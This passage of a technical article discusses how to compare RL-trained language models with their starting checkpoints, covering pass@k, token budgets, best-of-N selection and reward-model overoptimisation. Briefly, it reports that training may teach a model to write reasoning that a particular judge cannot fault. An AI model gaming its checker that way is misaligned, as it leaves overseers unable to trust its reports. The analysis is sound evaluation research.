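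A better check is to raise the limit until few answers hit it and the training effect stops changing. If that takes too much compute, researchers can test how many of the unfinished answers would have to be right to change the conclusion. Yang did this for DeepScaleR on 1,060 new competition problems, where the 32,000-token limit still cut off 7.8% of the starting checkpoint's answers and 0.7% of the trained model's. The crossover still passed the test when Yang relabelled up to 83% of the starting checkpoint's unfinished failures as successes.

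### Equal answers are not equal tokens

Even with a generous length limit, sampling k answers from each model may not use equal computation. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, for example, the trained model used about twice as many tokens per answer.

To hold tokens fixed instead, let $c_0$ and $c_1$ be the average number of tokens per answer for the starting checkpoint and the trained model. With a token budget of B per problem, the models can write about $B/c_0$ and $B/c_1$ answers. The training effect at equal tokens is

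$$T_{\text{tok}}(B) = A_1(B/c_1) - A_0(B/c_0)$$

Suppose the starting checkpoint solves each problem on a test 20% of the time and uses 3,000 tokens per answer. Training raises the success rate to 40% and the answer length to 6,000 tokens.

| | Starting checkpoint | Trained model | Training effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 answers each | $1-0.8^4$ = 59.0% | $1-0.6^4$ = 87.0% | +28.0 points |
| 24,000 tokens each | $1-0.8^8$ = 83.2% | $1-0.6^4$ = 87.0% | +3.8 points |

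Most of the lead disappears because the starting checkpoint can make eight attempts with the tokens the trained model uses for four. In this example, two attempts by the starting checkpoint succeed at least once $1-0.8^2$ = 36% of the time, so the trained model leads at equal token counts only if training raises its success rate per attempt above 36%. If training had raised the rate to 30%, the trained model would lead by 17.0 points when each model gets four answers but trail by 7.2 points when each gets 24,000 tokens.

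These figures are for coverage, so the extra attempts help this much only with a perfect checker.

Average lengths give only a rough match, because some answers are far longer than others. A more accurate method is to shuffle one model's recorded answers to a problem, add up their lengths in order, and note whether a correct answer finishes before the total passes the token budget B. Averaging over many shuffles and all the problems gives that model's success rate at budget B. Repeating this for each model over a range of budgets gives curves of accuracy against tokens, which show the budgets at which each model does better.

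When models are compared at equal total tokens, the tokens in failed answers count too. An answer that reaches a 32,000-token limit without a result uses tokens that could have gone to several shorter attempts. A lower limit may therefore help a model whose answers often run long, even though it cuts off a few that would have succeeded, so the length limit is another setting to tune for each model.

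Token counts still only approximate money spent and waiting time. Several answers to the same question can reuse the same processing of the prompt, and generating them in parallel saves waiting time. If the comparison is about money or waiting time, the horizontal axis should show that instead of tokens.

### Comparing models at equal computation

Wang and colleagues plotted accuracy against computation for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and a version of Llama 70B trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The ordinary model was competitive at very small budgets. At larger budgets the reasoning model was more accurate, and even 256 samples didn't close the gap for the ordinary model. So longer answers alone can't explain the reasoning model's lead.

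Wang and colleagues go further and describe a "reasoning floor" that ordinary models can't escape however much computation they use. Their experiments don't support such a broad claim, because they used no outside checker and chose among answers with methods such as majority vote, which can stop improving while coverage is still rising. Wang and colleagues also credit reinforcement learning, but this Llama model learned by imitating another model's reasoning. Yue and colleagues found that such imitation, unlike RLVR, could raise coverage even at large k.

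Researchers can also control the length of a single answer directly. In *budget forcing*, which Muennighoff and colleagues introduced in 2025, the software ends the model's reasoning early by inserting the marker that normally closes it, or prolongs it by replacing that marker with a word such as "Wait". Wang and colleagues cut the reasoning off early in a similar way and asked for an immediate answer. As they allowed less reasoning, the reasoning models' accuracy fell until it was no better than that of ordinary models. This suggests that much of the benefit of the training depends on using extra tokens. But a sudden cut leaves the model halfway through a calculation, so it may do worse than if it had planned a short answer from the start.

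### Thinking and non-thinking modes

Many recent models can answer either directly or after long reasoning. Comparing the two modes of one model holds the weights fixed, so any difference comes from how the model uses its tokens and not from further training.

Ma, He and colleagues (*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, 2025) made a reasoning model skip its thinking by filling in the thinking section with a short dummy passage. At equal token counts, the model did better without thinking on seven sets of maths, coding and theorem-proving problems, especially at small budgets. With about 700 tokens on AMC 2023, it scored 51.3% without thinking and 28.9% with it. A thinking model often hasn't reached an answer after 700 tokens, so the gap partly reflects the truncation problem that Yang found.

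Thinking models can do better than non-thinking ones on harder problems, even when both use the same number of tokens. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, compared thinking models with their non-thinking counterparts. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the two kinds had similar pass@k for the same number of tokens. The thinking models were ahead on AIME 2024 and further ahead on AIME 2025. The team couldn't tell whether the gap widened because the newer problems were harder or because the models had seen fewer of them in training.

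Their paper is better known for a second experiment, in which the thinking models' accuracy collapsed on large logic puzzles. In a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Lawsen objected that the largest puzzles required lists of moves that could exceed the models' output limit. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with n discs takes at least $2^n-1$ moves, so 15 discs take 32,767. Lawsen also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. These objections undermine the scores on the largest puzzles, but they don't explain why the models began to reason less as the puzzles got harder, which Shojaee and colleagues observed while the models' output was still well below the limit.

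When only one of the models being compared can think, switching thinking on or off changes both the skill being tested and the token budget. Oh and colleagues switched it off for the post-trained models in their main comparison because they measured budgets in attempts, and thinking would have given those models more computation per attempt. This also kept the post-trained models from using a method they had learned in post-training. In a check on BFCL, they switched thinking back on for two large models. Coverage improved, but the pretrained versions still caught up at large budgets, even though the thinking models could use more tokens per attempt. Switching thinking off therefore doesn't explain the crossover for those two models.

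### A protocol for matching the two models

Testing every combination of settings can take many runs. Three prompts, five temperatures and three length limits make 45 combinations, or 90 runs for two models. It takes less compute to tune the settings one at a time on a small, separate set of problems, first raising the length limit until few answers hit it, then choosing the prompt, then the temperature. The full test then needs only the chosen settings and one run with identical settings for comparison. Because the settings affect one another, truncation rates are worth rechecking at the end.

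| Setting | What can go wrong | What to run | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and harness | One model can't use the other's format | Both models with both prompts, then the best prompt for each | All four scores, and the share of unreadable answers |
| Temperature | A shared value suits one model better | The same range for both models, with the best value chosen separately for each k | The chosen values, and the result at a shared temperature |
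| Mixed temperatures | One model gets a more varied set of answers, or simply more of them | The same mixture and the same total number of answers for both | Answers per temperature and in total |
| Length limit | One model runs out of tokens more often | Higher limits until the training effect stops changing | The limit, and the truncation rate for each model |
| Tokens per answer | Equal k gives one model more computation | Success rates at equal k and at equal tokens | Average length for each model, and both curves |
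| Thinking mode | One model reasons at length and the other doesn't | Thinking on and off, where the model allows it | The mode used, and the tokens spent in each |

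## How the answer is picked and marked

Pass@k assumes a perfect selector, but a deployed system may return a wrong answer even when it has sampled a correct one. Yue and colleagues used pass@k because they wanted to know which problems a model can solve at all, and a vote or a reward model might discard the only correct answer.

### Three success curves for each model

Researchers can plot a model's success rate against the number of answers in three ways. The pass@k curve assumes a perfect selector. The other two curves show how often the majority vote is right and how often the answer with the highest reward-model score is right. The *selector gap* is the distance from the pass@k curve down to either of the others at the same number of answers. In the maths experiment by Brown and colleagues, the gap grew from about 42 points at 100 answers to 57 at 10,000.

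Researchers can estimate the other two curves from the same pool of answers they use for pass@k. With 512 answers to each problem, for example, they can draw random groups of eight, apply each selector to every group, and average each selector's results to estimate its success rate with eight answers.

The curves can move in opposite directions. Suppose 40% of a model's attempts at a problem reach the right answer, and the other 60% all reach the same wrong one. The reward model usually scores right answers above wrong ones, but 2% of all attempts reach the wrong answer through a derivation so polished that the reward model scores them above all the others.

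| Attempts | Perfect selector | Majority vote | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 92% | 32% | 84% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 15% | 60% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 2% | 13% |

When a model's most common answer to a problem is wrong, a majority vote settles on that answer as the number of attempts grows. Over a whole test, the majority-vote score eventually levels off at the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is right.

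The selector also changes how much training appears to help. Suppose training raises the share of right answers on this problem from 40% to 60%. With a perfect selector, the training effect shrinks from 20 points at one attempt to 7 at five and almost nothing at 25. With a majority vote, it grows from 20 points to 37 and then 69, because training has made the right answer the most common one. The interaction between training and sampling at 25 attempts is therefore −20 points with a perfect selector and +49 with a vote, for the same two models. A study that reported only coverage would suggest that training adds almost nothing at 25 attempts, even though it adds 69 points in a system that votes.

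If the reward model picks the answer and training leaves the polished mistakes at 2%, the trained model also falls to 13% at 101 attempts. The training effect then disappears because both models fail in the same way.

### Why the reward score rises while accuracy falls

In best-of-N, a rise in the average winning score as N grows is no evidence that the answers are improving. Each added answer either beats the highest score so far or leaves it in place, so the average winning score can't fall, even if the reward model is useless. If the scores were random numbers between 0 and 1, the average winning score would rise from 0.5 with one answer to 0.94 with 16, while accuracy stayed the same.

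Accuracy can rise and then fall as N grows. In the example above, best-of-N succeeds if the N answers include at least one right answer and no polished mistake, which happens with probability $0.98^N - 0.58^N$. This peaks at 85% with six answers. After that, another answer is more likely to add a mistake that the reward model scores higher than a right answer than it is to supply the first right answer. Researchers call this decline *reward overoptimisation* or *reward hacking*.

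Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, tested best-of-N selection on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. They drew 512 answers to each of 1,319 test questions from three small models, chose among them with a reward model and marked the chosen answers against the answer key. With an older reward model, OASST, the chosen answer's reward score kept rising with N, the number of answers it was chosen from. Accuracy peaked and then fell, and for Qwen3.5-4B it was highest with a single answer. At 256 answers, accuracy was 4.2 points above the single-answer level for Gemma-2-2B, but 0.5 points below it for Llama-3.2-3B and 1.5 points below for Qwen.

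The results were very different with a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. Gains reached 23.7 points for Gemma, 15.9 for Llama and 3.1 for Qwen, and none of the team's ways of choosing N lowered accuracy. The same three models generated the answers in both cases, so readers can learn little about sampling from a published "best-of-256" gain unless the paper also names the selector.

### Keeping the selecting score apart from the mark

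Marking every chosen answer is easy with an answer key, but a company with a chatbot may have feedback on only one answer per prompt. If it uses the reward model's score to estimate quality as well as to choose the answer, the reward model's mistakes count twice, because best-of-N tends to pick answers the reward model overrates and the evaluation then overrates them again.

Schweisthal and colleagues separate picking the answer from marking it. For each prompt, they first use a pool of unmarked answers to predict the quality of the answer that best-of-N would return. They then correct this prediction using the one answer that has a real mark. The correction is the difference between that answer's mark and its predicted quality, multiplied by how many times likelier best-of-N is to return it than a single draw would be. This multiplier depends only on how the answer's score ranks among the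 model's other answers. With N = 8, it is about 7.5 for an answer that outscores 99% of the others and about 0.06 for a median answer. Marks therefore count most for high-scoring answers, where overrating would do the most damage.

To test this, Schweisthal and colleagues used 3,973 further GSM8K questions and revealed one mark per question. They compared the corrected estimate with an uncorrected one that used predicted quality alone. The predictions were the reward model's scores, converted into probabilities of being correct using 3,500 other marked questions, which should have made them more accurate. Even so, the uncorrected estimate was off by 1.3 to 9.7 points at N = 256. From N = 4 upwards, its 95% confidence intervals never contained the true accuracy for any pairing of model and reward model.

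The corrected estimate was off by less than one point on average, but it was imprecise at large N. At N = 256, its intervals were 13 to 36 points wide and contained the true accuracy only 75% to 90% of the time. The marked answers are ordinary samples, and best-of-256 would return few of them, so the estimate was about as precise as one based on 25 questions. For large budgets, there is no good substitute for marking the answers that best-of-N selects.

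Noise is also a problem when researchers use the estimates to choose N. For Qwen with OASST, picking the N with the highest corrected estimate lowered accuracy in 73% of repetitions. Using more than one answer only when the lower end of a confidence interval showed an improvement reduced this to 14%.

RLHF training and best-of-N sampling can both optimise the same reward model, so its score will probably overstate the quality of both, possibly by different amounts. A fair comparison needs a measure that neither method has optimised, such as an answer key or human judgements.

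### Whether best-of-N is the best use of a reward model

If a reward model is imperfect, a cleverer method than taking the top-scoring answer might do better. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) studied this mathematically in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* They compare a system's average true reward with that of a better target policy, and show that the achievable result depends on two quantities. The first, ε², is the reward model's average squared error on the sampled model's ordinary answers. The second, C, is how many times likelier an answer is under the target policy than under the sampled model, averaged over the target policy's answers. They call C "coverage", which here does not mean pass@k.

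For any selection method, there are cases in which the system falls short of the target by at least

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

Suppose the target always gives good answers, and the sampled model gives those answers, in the same proportions, only 1% of the time. Then C is 100. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the reward model's typical error ε is 0.04, the shortfall can be at least 0.1, which is ten percentage points of accuracy if the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. More sampling can't remove this shortfall, because the reward model doesn't contain enough information to pick the right answers.

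Best-of-N with a well-chosen N can match this limit if no answer is too much more likely under the target than under the sampled model. If the ratio of the two probabilities is small only on average, best-of-N can do worse than the limit, and it gets worse as N grows past some value. Huang and colleagues proposed a more complicated method that penalises straying too far from the sampled model. They proved that it reaches the limit and doesn't get worse as N grows.

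Adam Block, who co-wrote the paper, reached a more favourable result for best-of-N the following year. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) shows that best-of-N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor when N is well chosen. Both results can be true because they rest on different assumptions.

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
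|---|---|---|
| Goal | High average true reward | High *win rate*, the chance of beating a fresh answer from the sampled model, with ties counted as half |
| Reward model's error | Average squared difference from the true reward | Share of answer pairs put in the wrong order, with a half for a mismatch over a tie |
| Distance to the target policy | Average likelihood ratio | How much of the target's probability exceeds M times the sampled model's, for a chosen M |

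The choice between average reward and win rate as the goal matters most when a few answers are extremely good or bad. Suppose ordinary answers have rewards between 0 and 1, and the target policy gives an answer with a reward of 100 in 5% of cases. A system whose reward model never detects these answers loses about 5 units of average reward, several times the range of ordinary answers. Its win rate falls by at most five percentage points, because beating an ordinary answer counts as one win whatever the margin. The earlier proofs that best-of-N falls short depend on rare answers of this kind.

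Sriraman and Block argue that win rate is closer to practice, since people usually train reward models on comparisons between pairs of answers. Win rate is a reasonable goal for choosing between two drafts of an email. For medical advice, average reward is the safer goal if the rewards reflect the harm, because a dangerous answer would lower the win rate no more than a clumsy one. For right-or-wrong tasks the two goals are equivalent, and tuned best-of-N is optimal in both analyses.

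Neither paper supports making N as large as possible. In the later analysis, the bound on the lost win rate has a term proportional to $N\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where ε is now the share of pairs in the wrong order. This term grows with N, but a second term falls because good answers become easier to find, so the best N balances the two.

Sriraman and Block also suggest a simple way to avoid the decline by returning a random answer from the top 1/M of the scores. In the earlier example with polished mistakes, setting M to 5 limits the choice to the top fifth of the answers. About a tenth of those are polished mistakes and the rest are right, so accuracy stays near 90% at both 25 and 101 attempts, while plain best-of-N falls to 60% and then 13%. But M needs tuning, and Sriraman and Block expect plain best-of-N to remain the usual choice when the decline isn't a concern.

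### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Even a perfect selector depends on how answers are marked, and a verifier that checks only final answers also accepts lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would be right once in a thousand attempts on average. With 1,024 attempts per problem, it would be expected to guess the correct answer at least once on about 64% of the problems.

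Language models guess much better than that. One AIME 2024 problem asks about rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola. Qwen2.5-32B wrongly assumed the rhombus was a square and put its centre in the wrong place, but still arrived at the correct answer, 480.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that such lucky answers make starting checkpoints look better than they are at large k. They propose *CoT-Pass@K*, where CoT stands for "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes before its answer. An attempt succeeds only if both its reasoning and its final answer are correct. If D of the G attempts at a problem meet both conditions, the score for that problem is

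$$1-\frac{\binom{G-D}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}$$

which is the chance that K attempts picked at random from the G include at least one of the D. Suppose 8 of 1,024 attempts reach the right answer, but only one of them reasons correctly. Pass@128 for that problem is 66%, while CoT-Pass@128 is 12.5%.

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RLVR on about 17,000 maths problems. Under ordinary pass@k, Qwen2.5-32B caught up with the trained model and even overtook it as k grew, as Yue and colleagues had found. Under the stricter CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every budget up to 1,024 attempts. Its lead was much smaller on the easier MATH-500 and AMC23, and it had none on Minerva, which includes many physics questions. For a different pair of models, whose starting checkpoint had already learned from a stronger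 model's reasoning, there was no distinct gap in CoT-Pass@K at large K on either year's AIME.

Training on final answers alone can still favour sound reasoning. Suppose 30% of attempts reason soundly and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the rest reach it 10% of the time. The average reward is then 0.34. GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, compares each attempt's reward with its group's average, so sound attempts score on average 0.56 above it and unsound ones 0.24 below. The update therefore makes sound reasoning more common.

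This stops working once every attempt in a group is right, because no attempt is then better than average. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model eventually answered most training questions correctly almost every time. For those questions, the median share of correct answers with sound reasoning was only about 70%.

### How far to trust the model judge

Checking so much reasoning by hand would have taken too much work, so Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as the judge. It checked each chain of reasoning three times, and they reported results for chains that passed at least once, a majority of the time and every time. If the judge wrongly passes 10% of bad chains on each check and its errors are independent, only 0.1% of bad chains will pass all three. But a judge that misses an error once may well miss it again, so the real share is probably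 higher. The team also checked many of the judge's decisions by hand, especially where there were only a few right answers and the judge had rejected the reasoning behind all of them, and agreed with it about critical errors.

The judge can also pass a flawed attempt by mistake. If 20 attempts at a problem reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and each has an independent 5% chance of being passed, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. A larger k therefore makes it more likely that a problem counts as solved because of a judge's error, as well as because of a lucky guess by the model.

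The judge may also favour one of the two models. Its instructions count missing steps and incomplete justification as errors, so it can fail a terse but valid solution. If the starting checkpoint skips more steps than the trained model, part of the gap reflects how fully each model writes out its steps. Wen and colleagues mention another interpretation of their results, that training taught the model to write reasoning in which this particular judge can't find mistakes.

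Yue and colleagues checked reasoning by hand. For each model, they took the problems it solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, where lucky guesses matter most, and looked for at least one correct chain of reasoning.

| Problems | Starting checkpoint | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Visual maths | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

They left out a seventh AIME problem for the starting checkpoint because skipped steps made it unclear whether the reasoning was correct. A judge following its instructions would tend to count such a case as a failure. In every row, excluding the apparent guesses removes at least as many problems from the trained model's total as from the starting checkpoint's, so these checks don't suggest that guessing explains the starting checkpoint's lead at large k.

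The samples are very small, though. The 95% confidence interval is about 80% to 99.9% for 24 out of 25, and 36% to 99.6% for 5 out of 6. The best evidence comes from GSM8K, while the gap found by Wen and colleagues appears on AIME, where the hand checks covered only six problems for each model. Finding one correct chain among all the attempts also doesn't show how many attempts a user would need to get one.

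Lucky answers are a problem for pass@k on AIME, but it is unclear how much they favour the starting checkpoint. A better test would have mathematicians mark a random sample of right-answer solutions from both models. They would not know which model wrote each solution, and they would follow an agreed rule for skipped steps. Their marks would show how often the judge errs for each model, and those error rates could be used to correct CoT-Pass@K.

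### Tasks where guessing matters less

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to guess. With four options, 16 random guesses will include the right one 99% of the time. Yue and colleagues removed such questions from their visual tests. For any task with a fixed list of answers, it helps to plot the score of random guessing beside the models' curves, although models can guess much better than chance.

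Code is much harder to guess, because a program has to produce the right output on every unit test. Both teams therefore treat pass@k as reliable for code, though weak tests can let a faulty program through. A faulty formal proof is even less likely to pass, because a proof checker verifies every step.

The two teams nevertheless got different results on code. Yue and colleagues found that the starting checkpoint caught up at large k, as it had in maths. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B, a model trained with reinforcement learning, kept a clear lead over its starting checkpoint on most versions of LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. The teams tested different models and training recipes. Lucky answers probably don't explain either result, so better marking alone won't settle whether training makes new problems solvable.

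## Measuring training in units of extra samples

Summaries and email drafts can't be marked right or wrong like maths answers, so developers usually give them a graded score, such as a reward model's rating, or ask people which of two drafts they prefer. Pass@k doesn't apply to graded scores unless someone picks a cut-off for success. But training and sampling can still be measured in the same unit, the number of answers one would have to draw from the starting checkpoint for the best of them to match a single answer from the trained model.

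### The distribution of the best score

Suppose the starting checkpoint answers one prompt many times and a reward model scores each answer. Let F(s) be the chance that a single answer scores s or less. The best of N independent answers scores s or less only if all N of them do, so its distribution is

$$F_N(s) = F(s)^N$$

If 90% of answers score 7 or less, one answer has a 10% chance of scoring above 7. The chance that four answers all score 7 or less is $0.9^4$, or 66%, so the best of four has a 34% chance of scoring above 7.

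One pool of answers is enough to estimate this for many values of N. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) uses 256 answers per prompt, sorted by reward-model score from lowest to highest. If one picks n answers from the pool at random, the answer at rank i is the best of them with probability

$$\binom{i-1}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{256}{n}$$

A pool of four answers, for example, has six possible pairs when n = 2. The top answer is selected from three of them, the second from two and the third from one. Weighting each answer's score by its chance of being selected gives the expected best-of-n score. The same weights give the expected value of any other property of the selected answer, such as its length or a second model's rating.

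### Win rate and KL divergence

To work out the win rate of best-of-N against a single answer from the same model, draw N + 1 answers and set one aside as the opponent. If no two answers have the same score, each of the N + 1 is equally likely to be the best, and best-of-N loses only if the best one is the opponent. The win rate is therefore

$$\frac{N}{N+1}$$

or 80% for best-of-4 and 94% for best-of-16.

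The KL divergence measures how far selection moves the policy. For each answer, take the logarithm of how many times likelier the new policy is to give it than the old one, then average over the new policy's answers. Let u = F(s) be an answer's rank, so that an answer with u = 0.9 beats 90% of single answers. Selection makes an answer of rank u likelier by a factor of $Nu^{N-1}$, the derivative of $u^N$. Best-of-4 makes the very best answers four times likelier and the median answer half as likely. The average logarithm is

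$$\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\log\left(Nu^{N-1}\right)du = \log N + (N-1)\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\log u\,du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

because the second integral equals −1/N. This gives 0.64 nats for N = 4, 1.84 for N = 16 and 5.91 for N = 1,000, so even very heavy sampling moves the policy only a moderate distance.

Both formulas assume that no two draws have the same score. Ties occur when the model repeats an answer or when the reward model gives two answers the same score. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that in general both formulas are only upper bounds, if a tie counts as half a win. Its simplest example is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Sampling can at most double the probability of the better answer, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The KL formula gives 4.5 nats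 at N = 256 and keeps growing as N increases.

The KL formula is accurate when every answer is so unlikely that N draws rarely repeat one, as with long replies to open-ended prompts. In one of Beirami's tests, which used the prompt "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already well above the true value at about 20 samples. Right-or-wrong scores produce even more ties between answers. If 10% of answers are right and the system returns a random right one, even unlimited sampling makes right answers only ten times more likely, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 10, or 2.3 nats.

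Some researchers still treat the formula as exact. For example, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses it to convert values of N from 1 to 405 into KL divergences from 0 to 5. If there are many ties, the formula overstates how far best-of-N has moved from the starting checkpoint, so best-of-N looks less efficient than it is on a plot of reward against KL divergence.

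### The equivalent N of a trained model

The *equivalent N* of a trained model is the N at which best-of-N from the starting checkpoint matches one answer from the trained model on a chosen statistic, such as the average score, the win rate or a percentile.

For the win rate, the conversion is simple. If the trained model beats its starting checkpoint with probability w, setting w = N/(N + 1) gives

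$$N = \frac{w}{1-w}$$

A model that wins 90% of the time is therefore worth nine samples. In the web-browsing experiment by Nakano's team, human judges preferred the reinforcement-learning model's answers 58% of the time, which is worth 1.4 samples, and best-of-64's answers 68% of the time, which is worth 2.1. If the reward model's scores decided the winner and there were no ties, best-of-64 would win 98% of the time. By human judgement, having the reward model choose among 64 answers was worth only about as much as having people choose the better of two.

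The equivalent N can also depend heavily on which statistic is compared. Suppose the starting checkpoint's scores follow a standard normal distribution and training raises the whole distribution by 1.03. The best of four answers from the starting checkpoint also has a mean of 1.03, but its distribution has a different shape. At percentile q, the equivalent N is log q / log F(s), where F is the starting checkpoint's cumulative distribution function and s is the trained model's score at that percentile. The figures below are calculated from this example, not measured in an experiment.

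| | Best of 4, starting checkpoint | One answer, trained model | Equivalent N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.03 | 1.03 | 4 |
| Standard deviation | 0.70 | 1.00 | |
| Win rate | 80% | 77% | 3.3 |
| 10th percentile | 0.16 | −0.25 | 2.5 |
| Median | 1.00 | 1.03 | 4.2 |
| 90th percentile | 1.94 | 2.31 | 10 |
| 99th percentile | 2.81 | 3.36 | 25 |

Measured by mean score, the training is worth four samples, but it is worth 2.5 at the bottom of the range and 25 near the top. Best-of-4 suits a customer-service bot better because its worst answers are less bad. The trained model is better for someone who wants an exceptional answer and can recognise one. Comparing only the averages would miss these differences, so it's worth plotting the two score distributions together and reporting several percentiles.

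The normal distribution is a reasonable choice for this example. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that reward gains behave much like the gains from choosing among independent normal scores. The uniform shift is also what ideal RLHF would produce. The usual RLHF objective is the average reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the starting checkpoint, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises it is

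$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting checkpoint's probability of answer y and r(y) is the answer's reward. Multiplying a standard normal density by $e^{s/\lambda}$ and rescaling it moves its mean up by 1/λ and leaves its spread unchanged. A penalty of λ = 0.97 therefore gives a shift of 1.03.

### An exchange rate for an image generator

In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, Bhatnagar (2026) measured the equivalent N of a trained image generator and called it the exchange rate. The statistic was accuracy, because the images were marked right or wrong. The method and its difficulties carry over to language models, but the numbers don't.

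The starting checkpoint, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, was trained with an automatic reward that checks whether an image contains the requested objects, colours and positions. On 398 new prompts, a single image was correct 41.2% of the time before training and 68.0% after it. An image counted as correct only if two automatic judges both approved it. The equivalent N varied with the selector, the judge and the type of prompt.

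| Who picks the image | Who judges it | Prompts | Equivalent N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect selector | Both automatic judges | All | 7.5 |
| Perfect selector | One judge, a vision-language model | All | 4.0 |
| A separate vision-language model | Both automatic judges | All | Over 32 |
| A person | The same person | All | About 8 |
| A person | The same person | No position requested | About 3 |
| A person | The same person | Position requested | Over 8 |

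The overall figure of about 8 for a person is too high for most prompts and too low for those that asked for a position. On prompts that didn't ask for a position, a person who looked through three images from the starting checkpoint found a correct one about as often as a single image from the trained model was correct. When the prompt did ask for a position, such as one object to the left of another, a person found a correct image among eight only 52% of the time, while a single image from the trained model was correct 92% of the time. A test set with more position prompts would have produced a higher exchange rate for the same model.

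For some prompts, there may be no practical number of samples at which the starting checkpoint matches the trained model. With up to 128 attempts per model on each prompt, the trained model solved 20 prompts that the starting checkpoint didn't, and the starting checkpoint solved three that the trained model didn't. The starting checkpoint then got 1,024 attempts at each of the 20 and still failed to solve ten.

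The equivalent N is also imprecise where the starting checkpoint's curve is nearly flat. On prompts about objects that the training reward couldn't recognise, the starting checkpoint reached 91.4% with 16 images and a perfect selector. It needed 22.4 images to match the trained model's 92.8%, so a difference of 1.4 points in accuracy changed N by more than six. Estimates of N should therefore include a confidence interval. Bhatnagar resampled the prompts and got an overall interval of 5.9 to 10.0.

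An exchange rate also lets readers compare the compute used by sampling and training. Best-of-16 with the vision-language model as selector used 16.4 times as much compute as generating one image with the trained model, and was still less accurate. At that ratio, the compute saved by using the trained model offsets each 1,000 GPU-hours of training after about 134,000 prompts.

### Drawing several answers from the trained model

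An equivalent N of four at one answer doesn't show what will happen when the trained model also gets several attempts. Suppose training has taught the model to reproduce best-of-M exactly, so that one answer from it has the score distribution $F^M$. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, designed a training method with this aim. The best of N answers from such a model has the distribution

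$$\left(F^M\right)^N = F^{NM}$$

so best-of-N after training equals best-of-NM before it. In this case, training has absorbed the work of sampling and done nothing else. This rule and the test based on it are derived here from the formula for the best of N.

If the horizontal axis shows the logarithm of N, pure absorption moves the whole curve left by log M, so the trained checkpoint has the same expected best score with N answers as the starting checkpoint has with NM. The expected best score can't fall as N grows, so the two curves never cross.

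In the normal example, three very different trained models all score 1.03 on average with a single answer, but their scores differ when each gets several attempts.

| | 1 answer | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 0 | 1.03 | 1.77 |
| Trained model that reproduces best-of-4 | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.34 |
| Trained model with every percentile shifted by 1.03 | 1.03 | 2.06 | 2.80 |
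| Trained model whose answers all score 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.03 |

The model in the last row has lost all its variety, and the starting checkpoint outperforms it with more than four answers. A real model might fall anywhere between these cases.

The test uses a large pool of answers to each prompt from both models, scored with the same reward model. The first step is to find the M at which best-of-M from the starting checkpoint matches one answer from the trained model. The second is to check whether best-of-2M, best-of-4M and so on from the starting checkpoint match best-of-2, best-of-4 and so on from the trained model. If M = 4 and the comparison runs up to best-of-16 from the trained model, the starting checkpoint needs at least 64 answers per prompt. If M differs between prompts, the trained model's averaged curve may not be an exact shift of the starting checkpoint's, even if training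 absorbed sampling on every prompt, so it helps to repeat the test on groups of similar prompts.

A trained model can beat the absorption prediction without having learned anything new. With four answers, the uniform shift gives 2.06 instead of 1.77, but ideal RLHF produces this shift only by changing the probabilities of answers the starting checkpoint could already give. The shift gives a higher score because it raises the probability of rare, excellent answers more than best-of-4 does. It makes an answer that scores 3 about 13 times likelier, while best-of-4 can't make any answer more than four times likelier.

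The curves can also cross under pure absorption if one score is used to pick answers and another to judge them. In the earlier example, where the reward model overrates polished mistakes, a model trained to reproduce best-of-4 would be right 81% of the time with one answer, up from 40% before training. With four answers, it would match the starting checkpoint's best-of-16 and be right 72% of the time, which is below the 81% that the starting checkpoint reaches with best-of-4. The reward model alone causes this crossing, so the composition test should use the selector's own score first and an independent measure of quality second.

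For right-or-wrong answers and a perfect checker, absorption means that a problem with success rate p before training has a success rate of $1-(1-p)^M$ afterwards. With k attempts, the trained model's chance of at least one success is

$$1-\left[(1-p)^M\right]^k = 1-(1-p)^{kM}$$

so its pass@k equals the starting checkpoint's pass@kM. If p is 10% and M is 4, training raises the success rate to 34%, and five attempts after training are worth 20 before it.

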